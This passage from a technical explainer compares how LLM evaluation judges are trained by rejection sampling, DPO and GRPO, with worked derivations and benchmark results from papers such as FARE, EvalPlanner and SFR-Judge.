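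The gain was also concentrated in hard chat pairs, where the score rose from 58.9% to 84.2%. The reasoning category went only from 78.5% to 81.0%, even though every training request came from a reasoning category. Step 2 produces worse answers that resemble the polished but off-target ones in RewardBench, which probably explains some of the improvement. The judge improved less on other tests. Agreement with human votes on MT-Bench went from 77.8% to 78.9%, and position-consistent accuracy on HelpSteer2 went from 56.5% to 60.6%. The final judge still did better on RewardBench when the right answer came second (91.1%) than first (85.5%).

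The filter in step 3 checks only the verdict. One training example in the paper asks for the percentage difference between 16,200 and 12,000. Both answers give 35% with nearly identical working. The judgment gives both full marks for accuracy, then picks A because "percentage difference" is a more precise term than "percentage calculation". A matches the label, so the judgment passes the filter and the judge learns to reason this way.

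Sampling many times makes such cases more common. If the judge has only a 10% chance of reaching the labelled verdict on some pair, fifteen attempts will produce at least one match with probability $1 - 0.9^{15}$, or 79%. This can yield a rare good trace when the pair is merely difficult, but when the label is wrong or the answers are equally good, the judge is trained on an argument for a mistake.

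### Foundational Automatic Evaluators

The best case for SFT comes from Salesforce. In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained two judges, called FARE, with repeated rejection sampling instead of reinforcement learning. They argue that reinforcement learning uses a lot of compute and breaks easily, which is why recent judges had been trained on small datasets for a single task. They also wanted to avoid a teacher model because of the mismatch described above. They expected a simple method with far more data to do at least as well as reinforcement learning.

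They assembled 2.5 million examples. About 1.4 million came from existing datasets with labels from people or strong models. To make the rest, they had 12 models answer questions with known solutions, up to 20 times each, and sorted the answers into right and wrong. They also introduced errors into correct tool calls (the commands an AI agent sends to other software). A third of the examples are pairwise comparisons. In the others, the judge finds the faulty step in a solution, checks an answer with or without a reference, or gives a score from 1 to 5.

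The researchers split the training examples into batches that don't overlap. For each example in a batch, the current judge writes four judgments. The researchers keep one correct judgment at random and discard the example if none is correct. They fine-tune the judge on what remains and continue from the updated weights on the next batch, whereas Wang, Kulikov and colleagues go back to the original model. Keeping only correct judgments is mathematically close to reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 or 0, but here the judgments are regenerated less often. The smaller judge writes new ones every 50,000 examples (about 50 rounds) and the larger every 250,000 (about 10 rounds). At 128 examples per update, the larger judge can make almost 2,000 updates on judgments from an outdated version of itself. The benefit of regenerating less often is that the researchers rarely have to switch between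 generating text and training.

To strengthen the signal from the verdict, the researchers deleted the reasoning trace from 40% of the kept judgments for the smaller judge and 60% for the larger. FARE is therefore a mixture of rejection sampling and verdict-only SFT. The researchers also sorted each batch from easy to hard, according to how many of the four judgments were correct. Sorting made almost no difference to pairwise judging but added 4.6 points on finding faulty steps.

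FARE-8B started from the base version of Qwen3-8B and was first trained on judgments from a larger teacher model, Qwen2.5-32B. FARE-20B started from gpt-oss-20B, an OpenAI model that already reasons before answering and uses 3.6 billion of its parameters for each token. The table compares them with J1 and RM-R1, two families of judges trained by reinforcement learning. RM-R1 first learned from a stronger model's traces. The table also includes two general models that Xu and colleagues prompted but did not train.

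| Judge | Training for judging | JudgeBench | PPE, correctness | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1-8B | reinforcement learning | 42.0% | 59.2% | 73.4% |
| RM-R1-14B | distillation, then reinforcement learning | 46.9% | 64.0% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | none | 52.3% | 64.8% | 79.9% |
| FARE-8B | repeated rejection sampling | 55.7% | 63.8% | 79.2% |
| RM-R1-32B | distillation, then reinforcement learning | 54.3% | 65.9% | 81.5% |
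| J1-70B | reinforcement learning | 60.0% | 72.8% | 82.7% |
| gpt-oss-20B | none | 59.4% | 71.7% | 89.9% |
| FARE-20B | repeated rejection sampling | 64.3% | 74.4% | 90.5% |

FARE-8B beats J1-8B on all three benchmarks, by nearly 14 points on JudgeBench. On the other two, it roughly matches the larger RM-R1-14B. FARE-20B beats J1-70B on all three with less than a third of the parameters. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first faulty step in a maths solution, FARE-8B scored 63.5, compared with 61.9 for StepWiser-7B, a specialist trained by reinforcement learning. A developer who wanted the most accurate open judge of that size in late 2025 would have had good reason to choose one trained without reinforcement learning.

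But much of the lead existed before training. With only a prompt, gpt-oss-20B was within about a point of J1-70B on JudgeBench and PPE, and 7 points ahead on RM-Bench. FARE's training added 4.9, 2.7 and 0.6 points, respectively. FARE-8B scored slightly lower than the ordinary prompted Qwen3-8B on two of the three benchmarks. The table shows that reinforcement learning isn't necessary for a competitive judge, but it can't show which method would have produced a better judge from the same data and starting models, because Xu and colleagues didn't run reinforcement learning on theirs.

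The training had larger effects elsewhere. FARE-20B rose from 73.9 to 84.4 on ProcessBench, about level with GPT-5. On When2Call, which tests whether an AI agent picked the right tool, it rose from 61.3% to 76.7%, although the training data included pairs from the same source. The judges also became less sensitive to the order of the answers. Averaged over the pairwise benchmarks, FARE-8B gave the same verdict in both orders 82.3% of the time, up from 72.6% before this training.

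The benefit was clearest when the judges were used in practical tasks. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B wrote ten answers to each of a set of competition maths problems, and the judge picked one. A single answer from Llama was right 24.7% of the time, and a perfect judge would have reached 53.5%. FARE-20B reached 49.9% when it explained its choices, compared with 29.8% for gpt-oss-20B. Some of that gap may come from FARE-20B's training on the same collection of problems. FARE-20B also checked answers against a reference while another model was trained by reinforcement learning. That model's average score was 14.1% higher, in relative terms, than when a program checked the answers by comparing their text.

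It is unclear how much of this came from better reasoning. FARE was trained to give verdicts with and without a trace, so Xu and colleagues could test both. Although a filter on verdicts had selected its traces over some 50 rounds, FARE-8B did better without the trace on all five pairwise benchmarks. Its average rose from 66.0% to 69.2%, and its JudgeBench score from 55.7% to 60.0%, the same as J1-70B.

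FARE-20B did depend on its reasoning for some tasks. Without reasoning, its score fell from 74.4% to 68.9% on PPE and from 84.4 to 73.3 on ProcessBench, though it rose by 12 points on When2Call. Xu and colleagues attribute the losses to OpenAI's earlier training, which taught gpt-oss-20B to reason before answering.

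## DPO on pairs of good and bad judgments

Rejection sampling discards every judgment that ends in the wrong verdict, whereas DPO keeps those judgments and trains the model to make them less likely. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a way to train language models on human preferences without reinforcement learning. DPO usually trains on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. To train a judge, researchers instead use pairs of judgments, each made up of a reasoning trace and its verdict.

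### Two answers, two judgments

Each training example for a judge therefore involves two pairs, which are easy to mix up. An example in Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), *Generative Reward Models*, shows both. A user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. Answer A is "Dolphin and shark." Answer B is "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins." A is better because B names three animals.

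One judgment favors A because B names three species when the user wanted two. Another favors B as more comprehensive and detailed.

| | Pair of answers (what the judge reads) | Pair of judgments (what DPO trains on) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Answer A, with two animals | the judgment that picks A |
| Rejected | Answer B, with three animals | the judgment that picks B |
| What decides | the label in the preference data | whether the verdict matches that label |

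Mahan and colleagues took these two judgments from a trained and an untrained judge to show what training had changed. But one judge sampled several times on the same answers will often produce both correct and wrong judgments. In *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2024) sort a judge's own samples into correct and wrong, then pair every correct judgment with every wrong one. They count a judgment that never states a preference as wrong.

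DPO needs both a right and a wrong judgment of the same pair of answers, so it can't use a pair if all the sampled judgments agree. When a judge has probability $p$ of being right about a pair, $n$ independent judgments include at least one right and one wrong with probability $1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$. For four judgments, that is 87.5% when $p$ is 0.5, but only 34% when $p$ is 0.9. DPO therefore trains mostly on pairs of answers that the judge is unsure about.

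As in rejection sampling, the label is a check only on the verdict. The judgment that correctly picks A also includes the complaint that A "lacks depth and detail" and gives only two examples, even though the user asked for two. DPO would make that complaint more likely along with the rest of the judgment.

### The loss

Write $o^+ = (t^+, y^+)$ for the preferred judgment and $o^- = (t^-, y^-)$ for the rejected one. The DPO loss on this pair is

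$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(o^+ \mid x,a,b)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o^+ \mid x,a,b)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(o^- \mid x,a,b)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o^- \mid x,a,b)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the judge in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the *reference policy*, usually a frozen copy of the judge from before DPO. Each fraction measures how much more probable a judgment has become since training began. The loss falls when the preferred judgment's fraction rises relative to the rejected one's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly a given relative rise affects the loss.

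This is the Bradley–Terry loss of a scalar reward model, with judgments in place of answers and $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in place of the score. *FestDPO* (2026) gives the short derivation. Suppose each judgment $o$ has a reward $r(o)$, and the goal is to maximize the average reward minus a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(o)\,e^{r(o)/\beta}$. Solving for $r(o)$ gives $\beta \log(\pi(o)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(o))$ plus a constant. The constant is the same for every judgment of the same answers, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. DPO therefore does not need a separately trained reward model.

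At the start of training both fractions equal 1, and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.69. Suppose training multiplies the probability of the preferred judgment by $e^2$ (about 7) and divides that of the rejected one by $e^3$ (about 20). With $\beta = 0.1$, the difference inside the brackets is $0.1 \times (2 + 3) = 0.5$, and the loss falls to 0.47. The loss would be the same if training divided the probability of the preferred judgment by $e$ and that of the rejected one by $e^6$ (about 400). DPO can therefore reduce the loss while making good judgments less probable, as long as the probability of bad ones falls by a larger factor.

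Many developers of judges therefore add the SFT loss on the preferred judgment, $-\log \pi_\theta(o^+ \mid x,a,b)$. Ye and colleagues give it a small weight. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*, include it because they consider a judgment with the correct verdict close to ideal, not just better than the other judgment in the pair.

A smaller $\beta$ lets the judge move further from the reference policy, because the probabilities must change more to reduce the loss by the same amount. Wang, Xu and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 0.7 when they retrained a finished 8B judge to evaluate answers that draw on supplied documents. The smallest value gave the best result on that task, 55.6%, and the judge lost little of its general accuracy. The same training starting from an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B reached only 45.2%.

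### Who writes the judgments

Saha and colleagues trained their judge, EvalPlanner, on its own judgments, which it writes in two steps. First, the model writes an evaluation plan from the user's request alone. For a coding request, the plan might list test cases. Because the model hasn't seen the answers yet, the plan can't favour either one. The model then reads both answers, works through the plan and gives a verdict.

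For each pair of answers, Saha and colleagues sampled five plans and eight executions of each plan, four with the answers in each order. This gave ten groups of four executions, and within each group they paired correct executions with wrong ones. A group yields at most four such pairs, so one pair of answers can produce up to 40 pairs of judgments.

The training data came from 17,588 pairs of answers to WildChat requests and 4,141 pairs of solutions to maths problems. Training had three stages:

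1. Fine-tune Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on one correct judgment for each of 5,000 requests, so that it learns the format.
2. Run DPO on the correct and wrong judgments for the same 5,000 requests.
3. Have the updated judge write new plans and executions for the other 17,000 or so requests, and run DPO again.

DPO may teach this judge little about planning. In the formula that Saha and colleagues give for their dataset, both judgments in a pair share the same plan $z$, so the plan's probability appears in both halves of the loss and cancels. DPO could then change the plans only indirectly, through the weights that generate both plans and executions. But they write elsewhere that the paired judgments vary in both plan and execution, so the actual data may differ from the formula.

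Wang, Xu and colleagues instead had a teacher model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, write 20 judgments for each input, then sorted the judgments by verdict. They trained the SFR-Judge models, with 8, 12 and 70 billion parameters, on 680,000 pairs of three kinds. In 70% of the pairs, both judgments contain a written critique and a verdict. Another 15% contain the same kind of judgments with the critique removed, to strengthen the signal from the verdict, as in FARE.

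The remaining 15% reverse the task. The judge reads a finished evaluation and reconstructs the answers it describes. The preferred output is the original answers, and the rejected output is a weaker model's attempt. This is meant to teach the judge what sort of answer earns what sort of evaluation.

EvalPlanner's 22,000 "preference pairs" are pairs of answers, while SFR-Judge's 680,000 are pairs of training outputs. Saha and colleagues list the two figures side by side and say that EvalPlanner beats systems with up to 30 times more data. But each pair of answers can produce up to 40 pairs of judgments, so the real difference in training data may be much smaller.

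*Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes RISE-Judge, which is trained first by SFT on a teacher's judgments and then by DPO on its own. The teacher, GPT-4o, judged each pair of answers in both orders. If it was right both times, its judgment became an SFT example. If not, the fine-tuned judge wrote six judgments, and the researchers made DPO pairs from those. Each stage used about 20,000 examples, and doubling the DPO data made no clear difference. This method saves the harder comparisons for DPO, but probably the mislabelled ones too, since a correct judgment from GPT-4o counts as wrong when the label is wrong.

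*FairJudge* (2026) takes its preferred judgments from a stronger teacher and its rejected ones from the current judge or a weaker one. Training can therefore lower the loss partly by making the judge favor the teacher's phrasing, even where that phrasing doesn't improve the judgment. Sampling both judgments from the same model largely avoids this problem.

### SFT against DPO

All four projects compared a judge trained by SFT on traces with one trained by DPO, and DPO was ahead each time.

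| Judge and test | Prompted model | Trace SFT | With DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalPlanner (70B, small training set), RewardBench | 84.0% | 86.8% | 90.5% |
| SFR-Judge-8B, average of seven pairwise benchmarks | 71.3% | 73.2% | 80.9% |
| RISE-Judge (32B), RewardBench | 87.0% | 87.7% | 92.7% |
| Mahan and colleagues' judge (8B), UltraFeedback | 67.8% | 67.4% | 73.9% |

Trace SFT changed accuracy by −0.4 to +2.8 points, and the judges with DPO scored another 3.7 to 7.7 points higher. A likely reason is that a capable chat model already writes judgments much like the correct ones in the training data, so copying more of them changes little. DPO pairs each correct judgment with a wrong one of the same answers, which adds information about which differences lead to the wrong verdict.

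The comparisons aren't equally fair to SFT, though. In EvalPlanner's comparison, SFT used one correct judgment per request, and DPO then used many more. When DPO used three plans and four executions instead of five and eight, its score fell from 90.5% to 88.8%. The number of samples therefore explains part of the gap, but DPO still led by two points.

RISE-Judge used pairs that GPT-4o judged correctly for SFT and pairs it judged incorrectly for DPO, so the gain from DPO may come partly from harder examples. The SFT-only judge also started from the base Qwen2.5-32B model, while the 87.0% in the table is for the chat version. Applying DPO directly to the chat version, without SFT, reached 91.8%.

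Much of SFR-Judge's gain came from training pairs that contain only verdicts and no reasoning, even though the judge wrote critiques when tested. Without these pairs, its average was 76.3%, so 4.6 points of the 7.7-point gain depended on them. The averages are also inflated for every judge in the comparison, because on all the benchmarks except RewardBench the researchers ran both answer orders and reported the better run.

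Mahan and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison. Their SFT and DPO judges both started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and learned from traces sampled from that model. The SFT judge learned only from the correct traces, while the DPO judge also learned from the wrong ones. On held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general requests, SFT did no better than prompting.

But verdict-only SFT and a scalar reward model also scored about 73% to 74% there, the same as DPO. The trained reasoning helped more on data unlike the training set, such as RewardBench, where the DPO judge scored 81.9% and the verdict-only judge 78.9%. Some of that 3-point lead comes from a majority vote over 32 traces, which Mahan and colleagues say added 3.8 points on RewardBench, more than the lead itself.

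The difference was much larger after training on UltraInteract, a dataset of maths, code and logic problems. In RewardBench's reasoning category, the verdict-only judge scored 70.8%, the prompted model 76.6% and the DPO judge 87.2%. Voting cannot plausibly explain the 16-point gap between the two trained judges. In the other categories, the DPO judge scored 75.0%, three points below the prompted model.

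Gains on RewardBench also don't guarantee gains on harder tests. With its full training set, EvalPlanner rose from 84.0% to 93.9% on RewardBench and from 64.9% to 80.0% on RM-Bench. On JudgeBench it rose only from 50.3% to 50.9%, two more pairs out of 350. A second version, trained from Llama-3.3-70B, improved from 48.6% to 56.6% on JudgeBench, so the result depends heavily on the starting model.

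### Judgments from an earlier judge

DPO usually learns offline, from a fixed set of judgments written by an earlier version of the judge or by another model. As training continues, those judgments become less like what the current judge would write.

Suppose the judge in the ocean example often prefers the longer answer. The dataset contains many judgments with this mistake, and DPO makes them rare. The judge might then overcorrect and reject any answer that includes even a brief explanation. No pair in the dataset contains this new mistake, because the old judge never made it. The remaining training steps keep lowering the probability of judgments the judge has already stopped writing. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) lists a related limitation, that DPO may explore varied outputs less well than reinforcement learning does.

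A partial remedy is to run DPO in rounds, with the updated judge writing new judgments before each one. Saha and colleagues tested this on RewardBench. One round on 5,000 pairs of answers gave 92.3%, and using all 22,000 pairs raised this only to 92.5%. Splitting the 22,000 into two rounds, with fresh judgments for the second, gave 93.9%. However, two rounds also allow more training steps in total, and a gain of 1.4 points is not large on a benchmark of this size.

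Mahan and colleagues found that repeated rounds of SFT on a judge's own traces could make it better or worse. A judge trained on GPT-4's traces scored 62.9% on UltraFeedback, worse than the untrained model. After two more rounds on its own traces, it reached 71.7%, and its RewardBench score rose from 69.6% to 78.3%. But when the first traces came from Llama-3.1-70B, the same procedure left the UltraFeedback score near 70% and lowered the RewardBench score from 77.1% to 63.4%.

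Within each round, the judgments start to go out of date again with the first model update. Online reinforcement learning samples new judgments throughout training. Whitehouse and colleagues used this approach for J1, which they compared directly with EvalPlanner. By September 2026, *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) had described reinforcement learning on the correctness of the verdict as the standard starting point for training a judge.

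### Newer answers and unseen questions

A judge can also go out of date because the models it evaluates improve. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, using competition maths problems with known answers. They divided nine models into an older, weaker group, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and a newer, stronger group, which solved 42% to 50%. Each test pair had one right and one wrong solution from the same model.

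They trained three judges (Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B) on judgments from a teacher, using SFT, DPO or both. One version of each judge learned from the older models' solutions and another from the newer models'. The table gives the change in position-consistent accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over the three judges.

| Change measured | SFT | DPO | SFT + DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
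| Judge trained on old solutions: new solutions instead of old ones | −3.0 | −3.4 | −4.3 |
| Tested on new solutions: judge trained on new ones instead of old ones | +1.1 | +5.2 | +5.8 |
| Tested on old solutions: judge trained on new ones instead of old ones | −2.3 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| Questions absent from training instead of questions seen in training | −2.5 | −5.8 | −6.3 |

Every judge trained on old solutions did worse on new ones, and no method was reliably better at preventing this. Llama-3.1-8B lost 5.5 points with DPO, and Ministral-8B lost 1.6. Those two judges each lost about 4 points with SFT, while Mistral-24B lost 0.9.

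The methods differed more clearly in how much they gained from up-to-date data. Retraining on the newer models' solutions added 4.3 to 7.0 points with DPO but at most 2.0 with SFT. On old solutions, two of the retrained DPO judges improved slightly and Mistral-24B lost 2.3 points. Singh and colleagues also continued training the old DPO judges on new solutions instead of starting again. Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B then scored within a point of their fully retrained versions on new solutions, but Llama-3.1-8B remained 3.3 points behind.

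DPO generalized worst to new problems. The test compared accuracy on problems that had appeared in training with accuracy on problems that had not, always using new solutions. Accuracy was higher on the familiar problems in 17 of 18 cases, and the advantage was more than twice as large with DPO as with SFT. Mistral-24B trained with DPO lost 8.0 and 9.4 points on unfamiliar problems. One possible explanation is that the judges partly learned the answers to the training problems, and learned them more thoroughly with DPO.

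These figures are differences, so a larger drop means that a test which reuses training questions will overstate a DPO judge's accuracy more than an SFT judge's. It doesn't mean that DPO judges were less accurate than SFT judges on unseen questions. The study used a fixed set of teacher-written judgments and did not include a judge trained by reinforcement learning, so it cannot show whether sampling new judgments during training would reduce the drop.

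## What each training method optimises

Rejection sampling, DPO and reinforcement learning all use sampled judgments and labels that mark each verdict as right or wrong. They differ in which model generates the judgments, how recently the judgments were generated, and how much weight each one gets.

The argument for reinforcement learning is that training should aim directly at what matters in use, which is how often the judge's own traces end in correct verdicts. Write $o = (t, y)$ for a complete judgment, and let the reward $R(o)$ be 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. *S2J* (2025), a paper on the gap between models' ability to solve problems and their ability to judge answers, defines the reward this way. The goal is to maximise

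$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,a,b,y^*)}\;\mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(o)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{(x,a,b,y^*)}\big[P_\theta(y^* \mid x,a,b)\big]$$

The outer average is over the labelled pairs, and the inner average is over the judgments the judge might write. The two sides are equal because the reward is either 1 or 0, so its average is the probability of getting 1. Training can raise that probability by making good traces more common or by making the verdict follow better from the trace.

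Distillation aims instead at reproducing the teacher's wording.

### The policy gradient

For a single pair of answers, the expected reward is $\sum_o \pi_\theta(o)\,R(o)$. The weights $\theta$ affect only $\pi_\theta(o)$, since the reward for a given judgment is fixed. Calculus gives $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, where $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises a quantity fastest. Therefore

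$$\nabla_\theta \sum_o \pi_\theta(o)\,R(o) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(o)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o)\big]$$

REINFORCE, a training method from 1992, is built on the policy gradient. It needs no examples of correct reasoning traces. The judge writes judgments, and each update makes them more probable in proportion to their reward.

The formula also shows what happens to the trace. Let $q(t)$ be the chance that the judge reaches the correct verdict after writing trace $t$, and let $p$ be its overall chance of being right about the pair. Probabilities always sum to one, so $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ averages to zero, and subtracting a constant from the reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Such a constant is called a *baseline*. With $p$ as the baseline, the part of the gradient that acts on the trace is

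$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(q(t) - p)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(t \mid x,a,b)\big]$$

On average, a reasoning trace becomes more probable if it leads to the correct verdict more often than the judge's other traces do, without anyone having to define what a good trace looks like.

### Filtering as a policy gradient

Rejection sampling takes $n$ judgments, keeps the correct ones, and raises their log-probability. One step of this moves the weights along

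$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(o_i)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_i)$$

which is the policy gradient, estimated from a sample, with a reward of 1 or 0 and no baseline. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes the same link from the other end, starting with fine-tuning that gives every kept sample a weight of one and then letting the weights vary. *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025) also derives filtered fine-tuning from the policy gradient, but assumes that right and wrong solutions push the weights in opposite directions wherever they differ. A single step on fresh samples doesn't need that assumption.

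A toy example shows how filtering on verdicts can improve reasoning. Suppose a judge checks the answers in 20% of its traces, and 90% of those traces end in the correct verdict. In another 50% it compares the answers' style, and in the remaining 30% it only restates the question. Neither approach helps it identify the better answer, so half of those verdicts are correct. The judge is therefore right 18 + 25 + 15 = 58% of the time.

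Filtering keeps that 58%, and 18/58, or 31%, of the kept traces use checking. If fine-tuning reproduces this mix and each kind of trace stays as accurate as before, the judge's accuracy rises to 62%. A second round of sampling and filtering raises the share of checking to 45% and the accuracy to 68%. Each round multiplies the odds of checking by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, so five rounds would bring the share to 83%.

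The second round helps because the judge writes new traces for it. Training longer on the first filtered set would leave the share of checking at about 31%. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) shows that rejection sampling moves a model towards the original model's distribution with the wrong outputs removed. The filtered set is also finite, so training on it for too long can cause overfitting. The equivalence with the policy gradient holds exactly only for the first update, because the samples go out of date after that.

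If the judge never checked anything, reinforcement learning could not make it check more often. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) makes the general point that no version of the policy gradient can make progress if the model never produces a correct output. A judge with two possible verdicts will nearly always produce some correct ones, but it may never write the kind of reasoning trace that makes them reliable. Distillation can supply such traces, which is a reason to use it before reinforcement learning.

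### What the wrong judgments add

A gradient step on the DPO loss raises the log-probability of the correct judgment and lowers that of the wrong one, both with weight $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the difference inside the brackets of that loss. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight starts at 0.05 and falls to 0.038 when $m$ reaches 0.5, so a pair affects training less as the model learns to separate it. If both judgments open with the same words, their gradients on that opening cancel. The judgments usually come from a fixed set, which goes out of date as the model changes.

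Huang and colleagues found that rejection sampling did worse than their other methods for training judges, which they attribute to the other methods learning from negative samples. The derivation complicates this explanation. With fresh samples, leaving out the wrong judgments doesn't change the expected step, because raising the probability of correct judgments necessarily lowers the probability of wrong ones.

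Training on wrong judgments as well as correct ones makes each update less noisy. Suppose the judge is right about a pair 90% of the time. Filtering gives every correct judgment a weight of 1 and every wrong one a weight of 0, and the useful signal is what remains after most of the correct judgments' contributions cancel out. Subtracting a baseline of 0.9 from the reward changes these weights to +0.1 and −0.9. The average squared weight, a rough measure of the noise, falls from 0.9 to 0.09.

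Training on bad samples also becomes risky once the samples are old. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains that fine-tuning on good samples alone is stable because a probability can't rise above 1, which limits how far the objective can increase. But a log-probability has no lower limit, so a model that keeps training on the same bad samples can push their log-probabilities down indefinitely and damage itself. DPO's shrinking weights reduce this risk, and online reinforcement learning reduces it by replacing the samples.

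### GRPO on a group of eight judgments

Reinforcement learning needs a baseline for every prompt. The older algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which does without the second model. For each prompt it samples a group of $G$ outputs and compares their rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ with one another. The *advantage* of output $i$ is

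$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Chen and colleagues trained their judge, JudgeLRM, using groups of eight judgments of each pair. Suppose five of the eight are correct, and each judgment gets a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484. Each correct judgment gets an advantage of 0.375/0.484, or about +0.77, and each wrong one gets −0.625/0.484, or about −1.29. The eight advantages sum to zero.

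GRPO gives every token in a judgment the same advantage, so, like SFT, it can't single out the sentence that decided the verdict. But if all eight judgments in a group have the same length and the same polite opening, the updates to that opening cancel, leaving only the updates to text that correct and wrong judgments don't share.

GRPO then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{k=1}^{|o_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,k}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,k},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

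Here $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in judgment $i$, and $\rho_{i,k}$ is the current probability of its $k$-th token divided by that token's probability when the judge wrote it. The clipping matters only when several updates use the same samples. In *DeepSeekMath*, the model made only one update before sampling again, so the ratio was always 1 and the clipping had no effect. Chen and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.5, so once a token in a correct judgment is 1.5 times as probable as when the judge wrote it, GRPO stops raising its probability. The last term penalises moving away from the reference policy.

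If all eight judgments are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair. When the judge has a 0.58 probability of getting a pair right, this happens 1.4% of the time; at 0.9, it happens 43% of the time. As the judge improves, a growing share of its training compute goes to such groups.

Huang and colleagues report that GRPO was much better than PPO for training judges, with 84.1% against 73.2% on RewardBench for Llama-3-8B. However, their PPO scores for Qwen2.5-7B match their trace SFT scores in every category, so at least some of the PPO figures may be copying errors.

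The table sets the methods side by side. For GRPO, $p$ is the share of correct judgments in the group.

| Method | Who wrote the judgments | Weight on a correct one | Weight on a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | a stronger model | $1$ | $0$ |
| Rejection sampling | the judge, before the current round | $1$ | $0$ |
| DPO | usually an earlier judge or a teacher | $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ | $-\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ |
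| Policy gradient with a baseline | the current judge | $1-p$ | $-p$ |
| GRPO | the current judge, or one a few updates old | $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ | $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ |

### Lucky verdicts and wrong labels

A pairwise verdict has only two options, so a trace with worthless reasoning still earns the reward half the time. In the toy case, 69% of the traces that survive the first filter contain no checking. This sort of training is much better suited to maths problems with numerical answers, because bad reasoning rarely produces the right number. If the worthless traces were right only 1% of the time, a single round would raise the share of traces that contain checking from 20% to 96%.

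A worthless reasoning trace can earn a reward on one pair by luck, but over many samples its average reward falls below the baseline. The number of samples this takes depends on how much more often the better traces are right. If they are right 90% of the time and worthless traces 50%, separating the two averages by two standard errors takes about nine samples of each. If the better traces are right only 55% of the time, it takes about 800 of each.

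Averaging doesn't help when a bad reason predicts the label. Suppose people tend to prefer the tidier answer, so comparing style gives the labelled verdict 70% of the time instead of 50%. The judge's overall accuracy is then 68%, and the traces that compare style are slightly more accurate than average. Filtering raises their share from 50% to 51%, while the share of checking reaches only 26%. Checking would still become the main method eventually, but more slowly. If a less thorough method matched its accuracy on the training pairs, filtering would never reduce that method's share relative to checking.

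*Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula in which the expected reward depends only on the probability of the correct verdict. Two judges with the same probability therefore earn the same expected reward, even if one gives good reasons and the other gives nonsense. In the extreme case, if a judge settles on its verdict before it writes anything, the probability of a correct verdict given a trace, $q(t)$, equals the overall probability $p$ for every trace. The expected gradient on the trace is then zero, so the reward does nothing to keep the reasoning sensible.

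Wrong labels cause a related problem, since they reward whatever argument supports the mistake. GRPO partly protects against this by accident. If each judgment has only a 5% chance of matching the wrong label, then 66% of the time none of the eight judgments in a group match, so all the rewards are zero and the pair has no effect. But when exactly one judgment matches, it gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight.

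Huang and colleagues tested the effect of bad labels by dividing a preference dataset into four groups by estimated quality. On the lower-quality groups, a scalar reward model's accuracy dropped sharply, even below random guessing, while their reasoning judge's accuracy stayed fairly stable. This suggests that bad labels have less effect on a judge that has to justify its verdict. Because the comparison was with a scalar model, it doesn't show whether reinforcement learning or the written reasoning made the judge more stable.

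### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Two experiments from 2026 show that rewarding only the verdict can make a judge's reasons worse. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro write reference reasons for each label and then check whether a judge's reasons agreed with them. They measured the share of correct verdicts whose reasons disagreed with the reference.

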